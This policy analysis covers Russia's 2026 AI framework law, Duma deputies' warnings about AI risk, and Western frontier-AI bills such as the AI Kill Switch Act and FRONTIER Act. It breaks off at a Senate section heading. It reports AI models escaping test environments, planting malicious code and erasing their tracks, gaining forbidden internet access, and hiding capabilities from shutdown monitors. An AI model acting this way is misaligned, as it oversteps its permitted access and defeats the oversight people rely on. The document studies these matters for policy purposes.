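"Cultural context" seems to be how the law's condition on values would be applied in practice. The institute specialises in software, so it may be well qualified to find security flaws, but it is an odd choice to judge spiritual and moral questions. The security agencies, which lost their role when the government dropped trusted models, would get a veto or something close to it, though it is unclear what they would look for.

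The package would also let developers use existing government datasets and request new ones, but not personal data or legally protected secrets. In its announcement, the ministry did not say where domestic models would become compulsory, which is probably the most important decision for foreign suppliers and their customers.

The criteria for national models may have become easier to meet since the summer. In August, Kommersant's *Модель поведения* (2026) ("Model of Behaviour") reported that developers would need exclusive rights to a model's trained parameters, architecture and source code. Timofey Voronin, a project manager at an analytics company, estimated that this would rule out about 90% of Russian companies that make AI products, because most build on open-source models. The November announcement requires developers to control the model's essential characteristics and be free to retrain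 it, but doesn't mention exclusive rights.

On 26 November, Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy and adopting a national action plan, according to Vedomosti (2026). The new law makes the president responsible for approving the strategy.

### Does the law address dangerous capabilities or loss of control?

The law doesn't require any developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. It also doesn't require evidence that people can correct the model or shut it down.

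Under the law's definitions, AI can improve its own functions independently, and a large foundation model may do better than people at intellectual tasks. The law attaches no extra duties to either property. Legislators may not have given this much thought, since Klerk traces the definition of AI to a 2019 presidential decree and a 2020 law, before today's chatbots existed.

The most relevant provisions are the duties on developers of sovereign and national models. Their operating rules must cover restrictions on use, updates and how to take the model out of service. A regulator concerned about loss of control could ask for a tested shutdown procedure as part of the rules on taking a model out of service. The technical documentation could also be useful, but it is unclear what it must cover. Pepeliaev Group translates the standard as enough information to assess whether the model is "safe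 to use", while Denuo refers to assessing its "information security". The Russian word *bezopasnost* allows both readings. A developer following the narrower reading would describe its defences against hackers and leaks but could leave out how the model itself might behave.

These duties also apply only to companies that choose to seek a status. A laboratory that doesn't want state support could train the most capable model in Russia without taking on any of them. Large companies such as Sber and Yandex have good reasons to apply, so the duties may still cover the leading Russian models. They won't cover the foreign models that Russians use, some of which are much more capable.

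Article 5 lets the government set requirements to prevent risks from large foundation models in particular industries. The government could use this power to require tests before a model helps run a power grid or a hospital. But the requirements would cover only the use of models in those industries, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and run it internally.

The March draft would have done more, though it was not a law about loss of control either. It would have required operators to suspend AI systems that began to act dangerously, and agencies could have used incident records to find patterns across companies. But the compulsory tests were for illegal uses by people, so they might not have found a model that resisted correction or behaved differently when it detected a test. The draft also exempted defence and state security, and the final law lets the president set separate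 rules for them.

### Is a light framework the right choice?

Grigorenko argues that the law should set the basic terms and leave the rest to decrees, which the government can change quickly. There is a reasonable case for this. Before the law, companies could call almost any automated system AI, and the state needs a common definition before it can decide whom to support. Technical criteria for models will also go out of date and need revising. Travina, who criticised the earlier draft, thinks the law introduced basic concepts that AI in Russia needed to develop further.

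The argument is weaker for liability and penalties. A government decree cannot override the Civil Code, and new administrative fines generally require an amendment to the code that lists them, which the law did not make. The ministry can therefore write a safety requirement, but for now it may have few ways to enforce one beyond refusing or withdrawing a model's status.

People harmed by AI still have some protection under general law. Article 11 refers questions of responsibility to existing legislation, and Klerk concludes that the company using an AI system will normally have to compensate outsiders for harm. It may then recover money from the developer if their contract allows it. This works for a faulty loan decision, but it gives developers a weaker incentive to prevent rare, very large accidents, because the company that pays first may go bankrupt before it can compensate everyone.

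Rights holders wanted payment for the use of their works in training, or at least a requirement of consent, and got neither. The exception is narrower than in March because it now covers only sovereign and national models, but those are likely to include the models of Russia's largest AI companies. Vladimir Korovkin of the Skolkovo business school told the news site NGS.RU, in an interview that 76.ru published, that the law doesn't specify who will monitor training or record violations. He also doubts that rules made for people copying individual works will suit AI, which uses works on a much larger scale. The government would presumably reply that paying for every work would leave Russian developers behind, but free use shifts the cost to authors and publishers without any vote on how much they should bear.

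Competition lawyers worry that the law will strengthen the same few companies. Large models already need a lot of money, computing power and data. Firm.One argues that state support and markets reserved for domestic models could make the developers of those models dominant, which would expose them to antitrust cases if they refused access to data or treated customers unequally. The rejection of Sheremet's amendment makes this concern more serious, because small firms will face the same procedure as Sber.

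Much therefore depends on whether anyone reviews the decrees. After the final vote, the State Duma (2026) quoted its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, promising that deputies would keep control and return to the law's main provisions by the end of the year. But that Duma was in the last weeks of its term, so the review fell to the next Duma.

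## What do Russian lawmakers say about AI risk?

Russian deputies talk about losing control of AI more openly than Chinese deputies do. Since 2024 members of four parties have raised it in public, and in February 2026 one of them called for a law against it. No such bill had appeared by early December. The Duma's work on AI dealt instead with election videos, driverless vehicles and support for Russian developers.

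### The warnings

| Date | Speaker and office at the time | Warning | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Alexander Khinshtein, chair of the information policy committee | AI that teaches and reproduces itself could be a threat | Comment to a news agency |
| January 2025 | Alexander Yushchenko, first deputy chair of the same committee | Uncontrolled use of AI could end in a "rise of the machines" | News agency's press centre |
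| August 2025 | Vyacheslav Volodin, speaker of the Duma | Chatbots give harmful advice to people in difficulty | Telegram post |
| February 2026 | Nikolai Burlyaev, first deputy chair of the civil society committee | Bots are conspiring against people | Duma round table |
| August 2026 | Andrei Svintsov, deputy chair of the information policy committee | AI could gain knowledge of weapons, and agents have escaped from tests | Comment to a news agency |
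| September 2026 | Anton Nemkin, member of the information policy committee | Autonomous agents could do serious damage in real systems | Comment to the broadcaster RT |
| October 2026 | Alexander Sidyakin, chair of the new committee on digital development and AI | Failures of AI agents could cause global "shocks" | Remarks to journalists in India |

Only Burlyaev made his remarks at a Duma meeting. The others spoke to journalists or posted online, and deputies can express alarm in those settings without having to draft legislation.

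In a brief remark that Klerk repeated, Khinshtein said that if AI could go on to teach and reproduce itself, the threat existed and people should at least think about it. He left the Duma that December to run the Kursk region.

Yushchenko, a Communist, spoke the day after Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, told the Duma that progress could turn to destruction. The news agency NSN (2025) quotes Yushchenko as saying that people could use AI for evil purposes and that the state must prevent this from leading to uncontrolled use. Like many politicians, he did not distinguish misuse from loss of control. By March 2026 he was more worried about Russia falling behind. He told the news site Lenta.ru (2026) that whoever mastered AI would set the pace of the world economy and, in a rare criticism of state policy, that Russia could not develop AI while blocking the internet.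 In June he wanted an AI law that was "reasonable, not prohibitive", according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026).

Volodin wrote that AI had given users advice that could only make a difficult situation worse, and mentioned several prominent American cases involving one product, which he did not name. Kommersant reported that he wanted chatbots to have parental controls, a trusted contact for emergencies and a way to call the emergency services directly. He also promised that the Duma would hold a discussion that November on protecting citizens from AI. China adopted something close to his trusted contact proposal in its 2026 rules on AI companions, but Russia's framework law contains none of the three measures.

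### A law against AI escaping control

Burlyaev, an actor and member of the party A Just Russia, made the most direct demand. On 24 February 2026, his committee held a round table on protecting traditional values in the media. The committee's chair, Yana Lantratova, said that bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI bots, were building an online state to replace the real one and to defend themselves against human control, and were writing manifestos about getting rid of people.

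Burlyaev admitted that he had not realised how far things had gone. He said that bots should have no channels for agreeing how to destroy us, and that the Duma should pass a law banning "any escape of AI from control". Kommersant's *От ботов до магов* (2026) ("From Bots to Magicians") treats the exchange as comedy. The same meeting also covered satanism and advertising by sorcerers.

The evidence in front of Burlyaev was weak. A language model can write a manifesto because it has learned from many of them, and the text alone doesn't show that it has a plan or any means of carrying one out. Burlyaev didn't explain what the law would require. It would have to bind the people who build and run these systems, since a ban addressed to AI would be pointless. It could, for example, require tests before release, limits on an agent's access or a working shutdown procedure. At the end of the meeting,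 Lantratova asked participants to send proposals to the committee. Around the same time, she told Kommersant's radio station that AI carried "huge danger" and that a Duma group was preparing large hearings on AI ethics.

Svintsov, of the nationalist party LDPR, had better evidence six months later. He told the state news agency TASS that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had left their test environments. In one case, he said, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then began erasing its tracks. In another, an OpenAI model twice gained access to the internet by forbidden means. According to Life.ru (2026), a news site that carried his remarks, he also cited a July petition in which more than 1,200 employees of American AI companies asked governments for a way to control the pace of AI development.

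These incidents were real. Svintsov said the companies had reported them, but CNews traces the Mythos 5 case to tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. This matters for legislators because Russia's framework law does not provide for such outside testing.

Svintsov also warned that information on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons was becoming easier to get, and that AI with access to it would threaten all humanity. It is unclear whether he feared people asking a model for help or a model acting on its own. Models that refuse such requests and checks on who uses them would address the first danger, while the second would require limits on what an agent can do. He expected that laws on the subject could take a very long time, but the Duma had rushed the framework law through the month before, so parliamentary procedure would hardly explain such a delay.

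A year earlier, in August 2025, Svintsov had described a slower way of losing control. He told NSN that people who hand their work to AI stop checking facts, and that within fifteen years they could depend entirely on what an algorithm shows them. A shutdown button would not help with this, since it can happen without any model escaping, but better education or a choice of competing services might.

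### The former FSB officer

Nemkin, a United Russia deputy who used to work for the FSB security service, gave the most careful warning on 15 September 2026, three days before voting began in the Duma election. Argumenty Nedeli's *Россия сказала свое слово в споре с нейросетями* (2026) ("Russia Has Had Its Say in the Dispute with Neural Networks") quotes his main argument, that a person can close the window if a chatbot makes a mistake, but if an autonomous agent has access to real systems, "the cost of an error becomes completely different". He was most concerned about agents that set their own tasks, work with code and files, and use the internet directly.

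This is a sound account of why agents need different rules from chatbots, but Nemkin proposed nothing as specific as China's 2026 guidance on agents. In the same remarks, which Lenta.ru also reported, he called for clear areas of responsibility and for preventing situations in which a person "effectively loses control of the system". But he opposed stopping or artificially slowing the technology, because other countries would keep developing it. He said the rules that took effect on 1 September were a beginning and that legislators should develop them as new models and agents appeared.

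Three months earlier, Nemkin had not mentioned loss of control when he listed the practical risks of AI for RIA Novosti (2026), the state news agency. The news of escaped test agents came out between the two statements and probably explains the change, although an election campaign also gives deputies a reason to comment on current news.

### The sceptics

At the round table, Oleg Leonov, a member of the New People party and a deputy chair of the same committee, replied to Burlyaev that AI did not exist. He called it "a marketing term" for a class of software with no intelligence or morals, and blamed the trouble on clumsy programmers.

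Leonov was right to bring the discussion back to the people who write the software, because a law can bind only them. But his point about the name has little bearing on the danger, since software that can log in to a server and change files can do damage there whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. He wanted legislation, starting with a ban on using such products to make pornography.

Other deputies doubt what AI can do. Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker, said in February 2026 that the Duma relied on natural intelligence for its laws because AI often lies and invents facts. He saw no need for a ban. The business news outlet RBC (2026) noted that a link with a ChatGPT tracking tag had turned up the month before in the explanatory note to a bill on youth organisations. The committee responsible said a staff member had used AI only to find a source. In October, according to the state news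 site Vesti.ru, Marina Kim, a member of the new AI committee, argued that AI cannot replace deputies because it lacks critical thinking and can never be as responsible as a person.

Oleg Garin, a member of the transport committee, told Kommersant's radio station that it was hard to say yet whether AI was a threat.

### Foreign models and traditional values

In June, Nemkin named two kinds of AI risk. The first was misuse, such as fraud, hacking and deepfakes, and the second was the effect on values of the images and ideas that spread through AI content. He gave the example of a village house, which he said a foreign model will probably draw as something like an American farm. The picture then spreads through advertising and media and, in his view, shapes how Russian children see the world. He wanted to protect young people from the influence of "unfriendly states", an official term for countries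 that have imposed sanctions on Russia. According to Mail.ru, RIA Novosti carried his view the next day that banning children from using AI was unlikely to work and that adults should explain the technology to them.

The farmhouse example reflects a real problem. Models learn from text and pictures their developers collect, much of which is American, and speakers of many languages complain about the results. A deputy who sees cultural influence as one of the two main dangers of AI will naturally want models with the right content, and the framework law follows this approach by making state support depend on "traditional values". However, depicting Russian life accurately would not prevent a model from being misused, for example to help someone break into a bank.

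Deputies also raise the argument about foreign models when they discuss losing control of AI. Nemkin said in September that Russia cannot control the risks of AI if the essential technology and computing power are outside its jurisdiction. Alexander Ivachev, a Communist on the new committee, told Life.ru in November that AI agents can base their answers on distorted data and act against the state's interests, and concluded that Russia needs its own sovereign model.

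This is partly correct, because Russian officials cannot inspect a model that runs in California, and its owner could cut off Russian users overnight. A domestic model would solve both problems, but not the one Svintsov described. The models that got out of their test environments belonged to American companies, which had every legal power over them. Keeping an AI system under human control is a technical problem that a Russian laboratory would face too. By presenting control as a matter of ownership, deputies use a reason for caution to argue for building faster.

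Volodin's cases and the incidents that Svintsov cited were American. None of these deputies pointed to a failure by a Russian model, although Russians use YandexGPT and GigaChat every day. Warning about American AI is also safer for deputies, because it supports government policy and does not embarrass Sber, the state-controlled company that makes GigaChat.

Concern for traditional values has nevertheless produced some reasonable ideas about protecting users. At the February round table Fyodor Lukyanov, a priest who heads the Orthodox Church's commission on the family, wanted chatbots to carry a large notice, like the warning on cigarettes, that users are not talking to a person. He also wanted developers to make chatbots less human-like, because the Church had seen suicides among children who treated a program as a person. RIA Novosti reports that he also opposed any legal personhood for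 AI, so that it could never sue people. Two months later, Chinese regulators acted on much the same worry when they banned virtual partners for minors. In Russia the idea came from a guest at the Duma, and the framework law does not include it.

### The new committee

The Duma elected on 18–20 September 2026 created a committee on digital development and AI at its first sitting, on 30 September. Vesti.ru's *В Госдуме IX созыва создали комитет по ИИ и цифровому развитию* ("The Ninth State Duma Has Created a Committee on AI and Digital Development") lists the committee's subjects as AI, digital platforms, online marketplaces and unmanned systems. The information policy committee, which used to handle AI, continues separately.

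Sidyakin, the chair, began as an election lawyer and has run the central staff of United Russia, the ruling party, since December 2021. His party work on technology included a centre for unmanned systems, which helped developers of military and dual-use projects with the paperwork for wartime procurement. Vedomosti reported his likely appointment on 24 September, citing four people close to the presidential administration, who then expected a committee on "technological leadership". Deputies voted six days later. The Kremlin therefore probably had a large part in choosing him, and the original name suggests that it wanted the committee to focus on that goal.

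United Russia has 349 of the Duma's 450 seats, according to the party's own count, as reported by The Insider (2026), an independent Russian outlet. The Communist Party and other parties have members on the committee, but they can't pass anything without United Russia.

Nemkin became first deputy chair. In October he told Life.ru that the committee would provide the legal basis for technological sovereignty and help Russian research reach industry, medicine, farming and government faster. Its agenda includes computing infrastructure, data, robots, unmanned vehicles and experimental legal regimes, which let companies test products under special rules. He wanted to avoid "excessive restrictions" while ensuring that people use the technology safely and responsibly. He did not list control over AI agents among the committee's tasks, although he had warned about them a month earlier.

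Sidyakin came closer to it on 27 October, at a parliamentary forum of the BRICS countries in India, where Volodin also proposed a joint expert council on AI. Interfax reports that Sidyakin named three subjects for legislation:

- Robots that move through streets or fly could injure people, so the law should settle insurance and liability.
- AI agents can make decisions without a person, and failures could lead to "shocks of a global nature". The law should decide who answers for them.
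- Developers train AI on other people's works and data, which raises questions of copyright.

A liability rule for AI agents would do much more to deter small accidents than to prevent a shock on the scale Sidyakin mentioned. If a company in Kazan let an agent manage its servers and the agent deleted a client's records, the rule would decide whether the developer or the company pays, so both would have a reason to be careful. Preventing a larger shock requires duties that apply before an accident, such as testing the agent and restricting its access, and Sidyakin did not mention any.

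The committee has meanwhile agreed to give up paper documents, and Sidyakin plans an AI agent to analyse bills. Ivachev says most deputies already use AI agents of various kinds.

### What has become law?

The clearest case of deputies acting on a warning is the law the Duma passed in April 2026 on AI-generated images and voices in election campaign material. Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) explains that campaigners may imitate a person only if that person is an adult Russian citizen who has agreed in writing. Parties may use AI images and voices of their candidates, and candidates may use their own.

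Putin signed the law on 2 May, in time for the September vote. Ella Pamfilova, the head of the Central Election Commission, had called the use of AI in campaigns a "growing challenge". Vladimir Dzhabarov, who heads the Federation Council's commission on state sovereignty, said hostile forces were looking for AI specialists to interfere in elections, according to www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026).

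The consent rule should protect a candidate from a rival's fake video, but it will do less against the foreign interference that Dzhabarov described, because an anonymous group abroad can ignore it. The rule also seems to exclude AI satire from campaign material, since few politicians would give written consent to it. Like the Chinese labelling rules, it can therefore be used to restrict political speech as well as to prevent deception.

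Deputies were much less keen on general labelling. In mid-April the information policy committee recommended rejecting a bill that would require labels on AI content online. Anton Gorelkin, a deputy chair of the committee, said it would mean labelling "90% of the entire internet", while scammers would label nothing (Business Magazine, *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online*, 2026).

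His argument holds for swindlers but is weaker for ordinary content, where labels can help people recognise AI images even if a minority of users cheat. China has required such labels since 2025. The committee took this position while the digital ministry was still consulting on compulsory labelling. The July law gave the committee what it wanted, though complaints from businesses may have had more influence. A newer bill has since reopened the question.

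The bill on automated vehicles is the committee's first large piece of safety legislation. Like China's revision of its traffic law, it came from the government. It defines six levels of autonomy, the highest with no driver in the cabin. Driverless cars now run only as an experiment, in the Sirius district on the Black Sea, the technology town of Innopolis and on part of a motorway. At a committee session in Ufa in December, Sidyakin said he hoped the Duma would pass the bill at first reading before the New Year. He expects at least 10,000 driverless cars on Russian roads by 2030, according to Bashinform, the regional news agency. Legislators still have to decide how owners, developers and manufacturers will share liability.

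Until then, much depends on the experimental regimes. Amendments passed in June 2026 allow them to last five years, and Sidyakin said a region could now introduce "any regulation" under them. He presented this power as a way to find rules that suit drones and other machines, though a region could in principle use it to impose stricter tests.

### Why has no warning about loss of control become a bill?

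The March draft's duty to suspend dangerous systems came closest to a rule on loss of control, but the government later removed it. Yushchenko had supported the draft, but deputies did not restore the duty when the shorter bill reached the Duma in July. Natalya Kasperskaya, the president of the security software group InfoWatch, told the business radio station BFM (2026) that the law was originally meant to reduce the risks of AI and now only prescribed its use, and that she could not see why anyone needed it in that form.

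Deputies' dependence on the government explains much of this. On 9 June Nemkin, who coordinated United Russia's digital project, said only that deputies hoped to begin considering a framework law before the end of the year. The government introduced one sixteen days later, and Nemkin had given no sign of knowing it was so close. Deputies with so little say over the timetable are unlikely to write a technically difficult safety law on their own.

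Russian lawmakers could have proposed amendments or submitted a short bill, as they do on many other subjects, but their public statements suggest that most didn't want to. Yushchenko and Nemkin both feared falling behind other countries, and neither wanted strict limits on developers. Burlyaev wanted a ban, but he had only just learned about the subject.

AI agents are the issue most likely to lead to a change. At the Ufa session, Sidyakin treated them as the committee's next big subject after vehicles, and Bashinform reported that Putin had already told legislators to do more work in this area. The committee has not announced a text or a date. A bill that covered only liability would not address Nemkin's warning.

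## What have Western legislatures done about advanced AI?

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that put safety duties on developers of frontier AI, but the US Congress and the UK Parliament have not. Members of Congress produced a series of bills in the second half of 2026, several of which deal directly with loss of control, but none had become law by early December.

### The EU's duties for the largest models

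The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally keep technical documentation, give other firms the information they need to build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't belong in the group. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold.

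Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders

These duties are short and general. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting them. Companies that sign must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model against that level and report the results to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with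 Article 55, but has to find its own way to show that it does.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and take a model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

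The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, left these duties in place. The amendments mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The amendments also gave the AI Office more responsibility for supervising products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

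European business leaders had asked for a longer pause, because companies were preparing for rules whose technical standards did not exist yet. Civil rights groups replied that a longer pause would delay protection for people whom a faulty system denies a job or a loan. Both arguments concern everyday uses of AI. A bigger weakness for loss of control is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission interprets the systemic-risk duties as starting with the main training run, but a company that keeps its best model for internal use could argue that the duties do not apply to that model.

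### Britain's unwritten bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 British election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. Ministers then postponed the bill, and Britain still has no statute with special duties for frontier developers.

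British ministers have preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicine and finance. For the most capable models, they rely on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tested Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute has technical staff and can change its tests much faster than Parliament can change a law. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot demand access to a model or block its release if the test results are bad.

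Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed his own bill on advanced AI. Bills from members outside the government get very little debating time and rarely become law unless ministers support them. A bill by the Conservative peer Chris Holmes to create an AI authority passed the House of Lords in 2024 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025, but the government did not take it up.

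Sobel has some support in principle. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two Houses of Parliament had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support shows that the subject is respectable in Westminster, but the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and need not make time for it.

### The state laws that already bind American developers

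California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the EU's AI Act does not clearly require. The law protects employees who report dangers. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot use the law to order a company to stop training or withdraw a model.

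New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators passed a third frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026.

Congress has borrowed heavily from these laws. California defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to Counsel Stack, an online collection of statutes. The main federal bill uses the same definition almost word for word.

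### How the pressure on Congress grew

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a House bill on self-improving AI responds to the July petition by AI company employees, which the Russian deputy Svintsov also cited.

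In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in protest and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

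Lawmakers used these statements as evidence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called on House Speaker Mike Johnson to bring members back to Washington because several companies had conceded that "what they are creating is not safe". Johnson refused to hold an emergency session. *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should not panic and that Congress must not smother innovation or lose the race with China. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed party leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

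President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. The House had only one more week scheduled before the November elections, so the accord was the main federal response that autumn.

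### Five federal proposals

Two of the five best-known proposals are bills in House committees, and a third is a bill introduced in both houses. The other two were still being planned or negotiated when their sponsors last discussed them publicly.

| Proposal | Trigger for the strongest power | Agency | Strongest power | Heaviest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | A serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown | $20 million a day | Introduced 23 July |
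| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Department of Commerce | Suspend development, release or internal use | $10 million per violation per day; prosecution if wilful | Introduced 23 July |
| Senate proposal (Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune) | A model the government considers unsafe | Department of Commerce | Block a release, subject to the courts | Not reported | Talks stalled in September |
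| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligent capabilities | New cabinet department | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Introduced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | AI that can improve itself | New agency | Ban until safeguards exist | Criminal penalties | Announced in September, still planned in mid-November |

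### A power to switch systems off

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill applies to any company that offers an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain a working way to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down.

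The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these means after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
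- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires any damage, so the department could act on the others before anyone was hurt. The fourth kind is extremely broad. It might include a coding assistant that removes a safety check to finish a task, and companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days. The department would probably need to narrow the definition in practice to avoid getting more reports than it could handle.

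A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The usual maximum fine would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for disobeying an emergency order.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The department could argue that a test is no longer structured once a model leaves its controlled environment. But the bill's other conditions depend on the company offering the system to outsiders, so unreleased models could still fall outside it.

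Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that a government kill switch is the wrong response to one incident. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says that by most accounts the system involved did what its operators directed it to do. He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a power in time, and that companies might treat the official standard as enough and stop competing to be safer.

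The objection about speed is a good one, because software can do a lot of damage while a cabinet secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, as the bill requires. The objection is weaker against the other half of the bill, which would make companies build and maintain their own controls, since their engineers could use those immediately. Neither half would do much about a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on other people's computers.

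### Audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took it from a broader 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which they had released in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three tiers, each of which takes on the duties of the tier below:

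- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to. It must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A *large* frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. It must publish a risk plan, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
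- A *very large* frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also let a government-licensed organisation assess its precautions at least every six months.

If a company promised in its plan to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, the auditor would check whether it ran the tests, while the licensed assessor would judge whether the tests and the company's response to them were good enough. California's law relies mainly on companies' own plans, so the licensed assessment would be a considerable change.

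Precautions count as "good enough" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each would be. This test avoids banning a useful model over a tiny danger, but it could also allow a large danger if the promised benefits were larger. Assessors would also have to estimate the value of cures not yet discovered and the risk of disasters that have never happened.

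An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could continue only if the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing, after which the company could go to court.

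Because the FRONTIER Act covers internal use, it deals with unreleased models better than the Kill Switch Act. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even during a test, so a company would have had to report something like the Hugging Face breach if it involved loss of control. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so whether an incident qualifies could be disputed when a company has only 72 hours to decide.

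Another weakness is that a new under secretary for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The bill would also make the commerce secretary's order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would therefore have to reconcile it with the Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to a different department. Even without either bill, the government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A written procedure with deadlines and a hearing could be an improvement for companies.

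Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill partly addresses this concern by letting companies limit auditors' notes, remove sensitive passages from the published report and require auditors to read documents on company premises. These protections could make an audit less useful to the public, though the auditor would still see the original documents.

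The FRONTIER Act had eleven co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined package that could reach the House floor in December. The House Science Committee had approved eleven other bills from the original draft, but they deal mostly with research, education and similar subjects.

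Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft legislation. It also requires testing and independent evaluation, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The Senate talks

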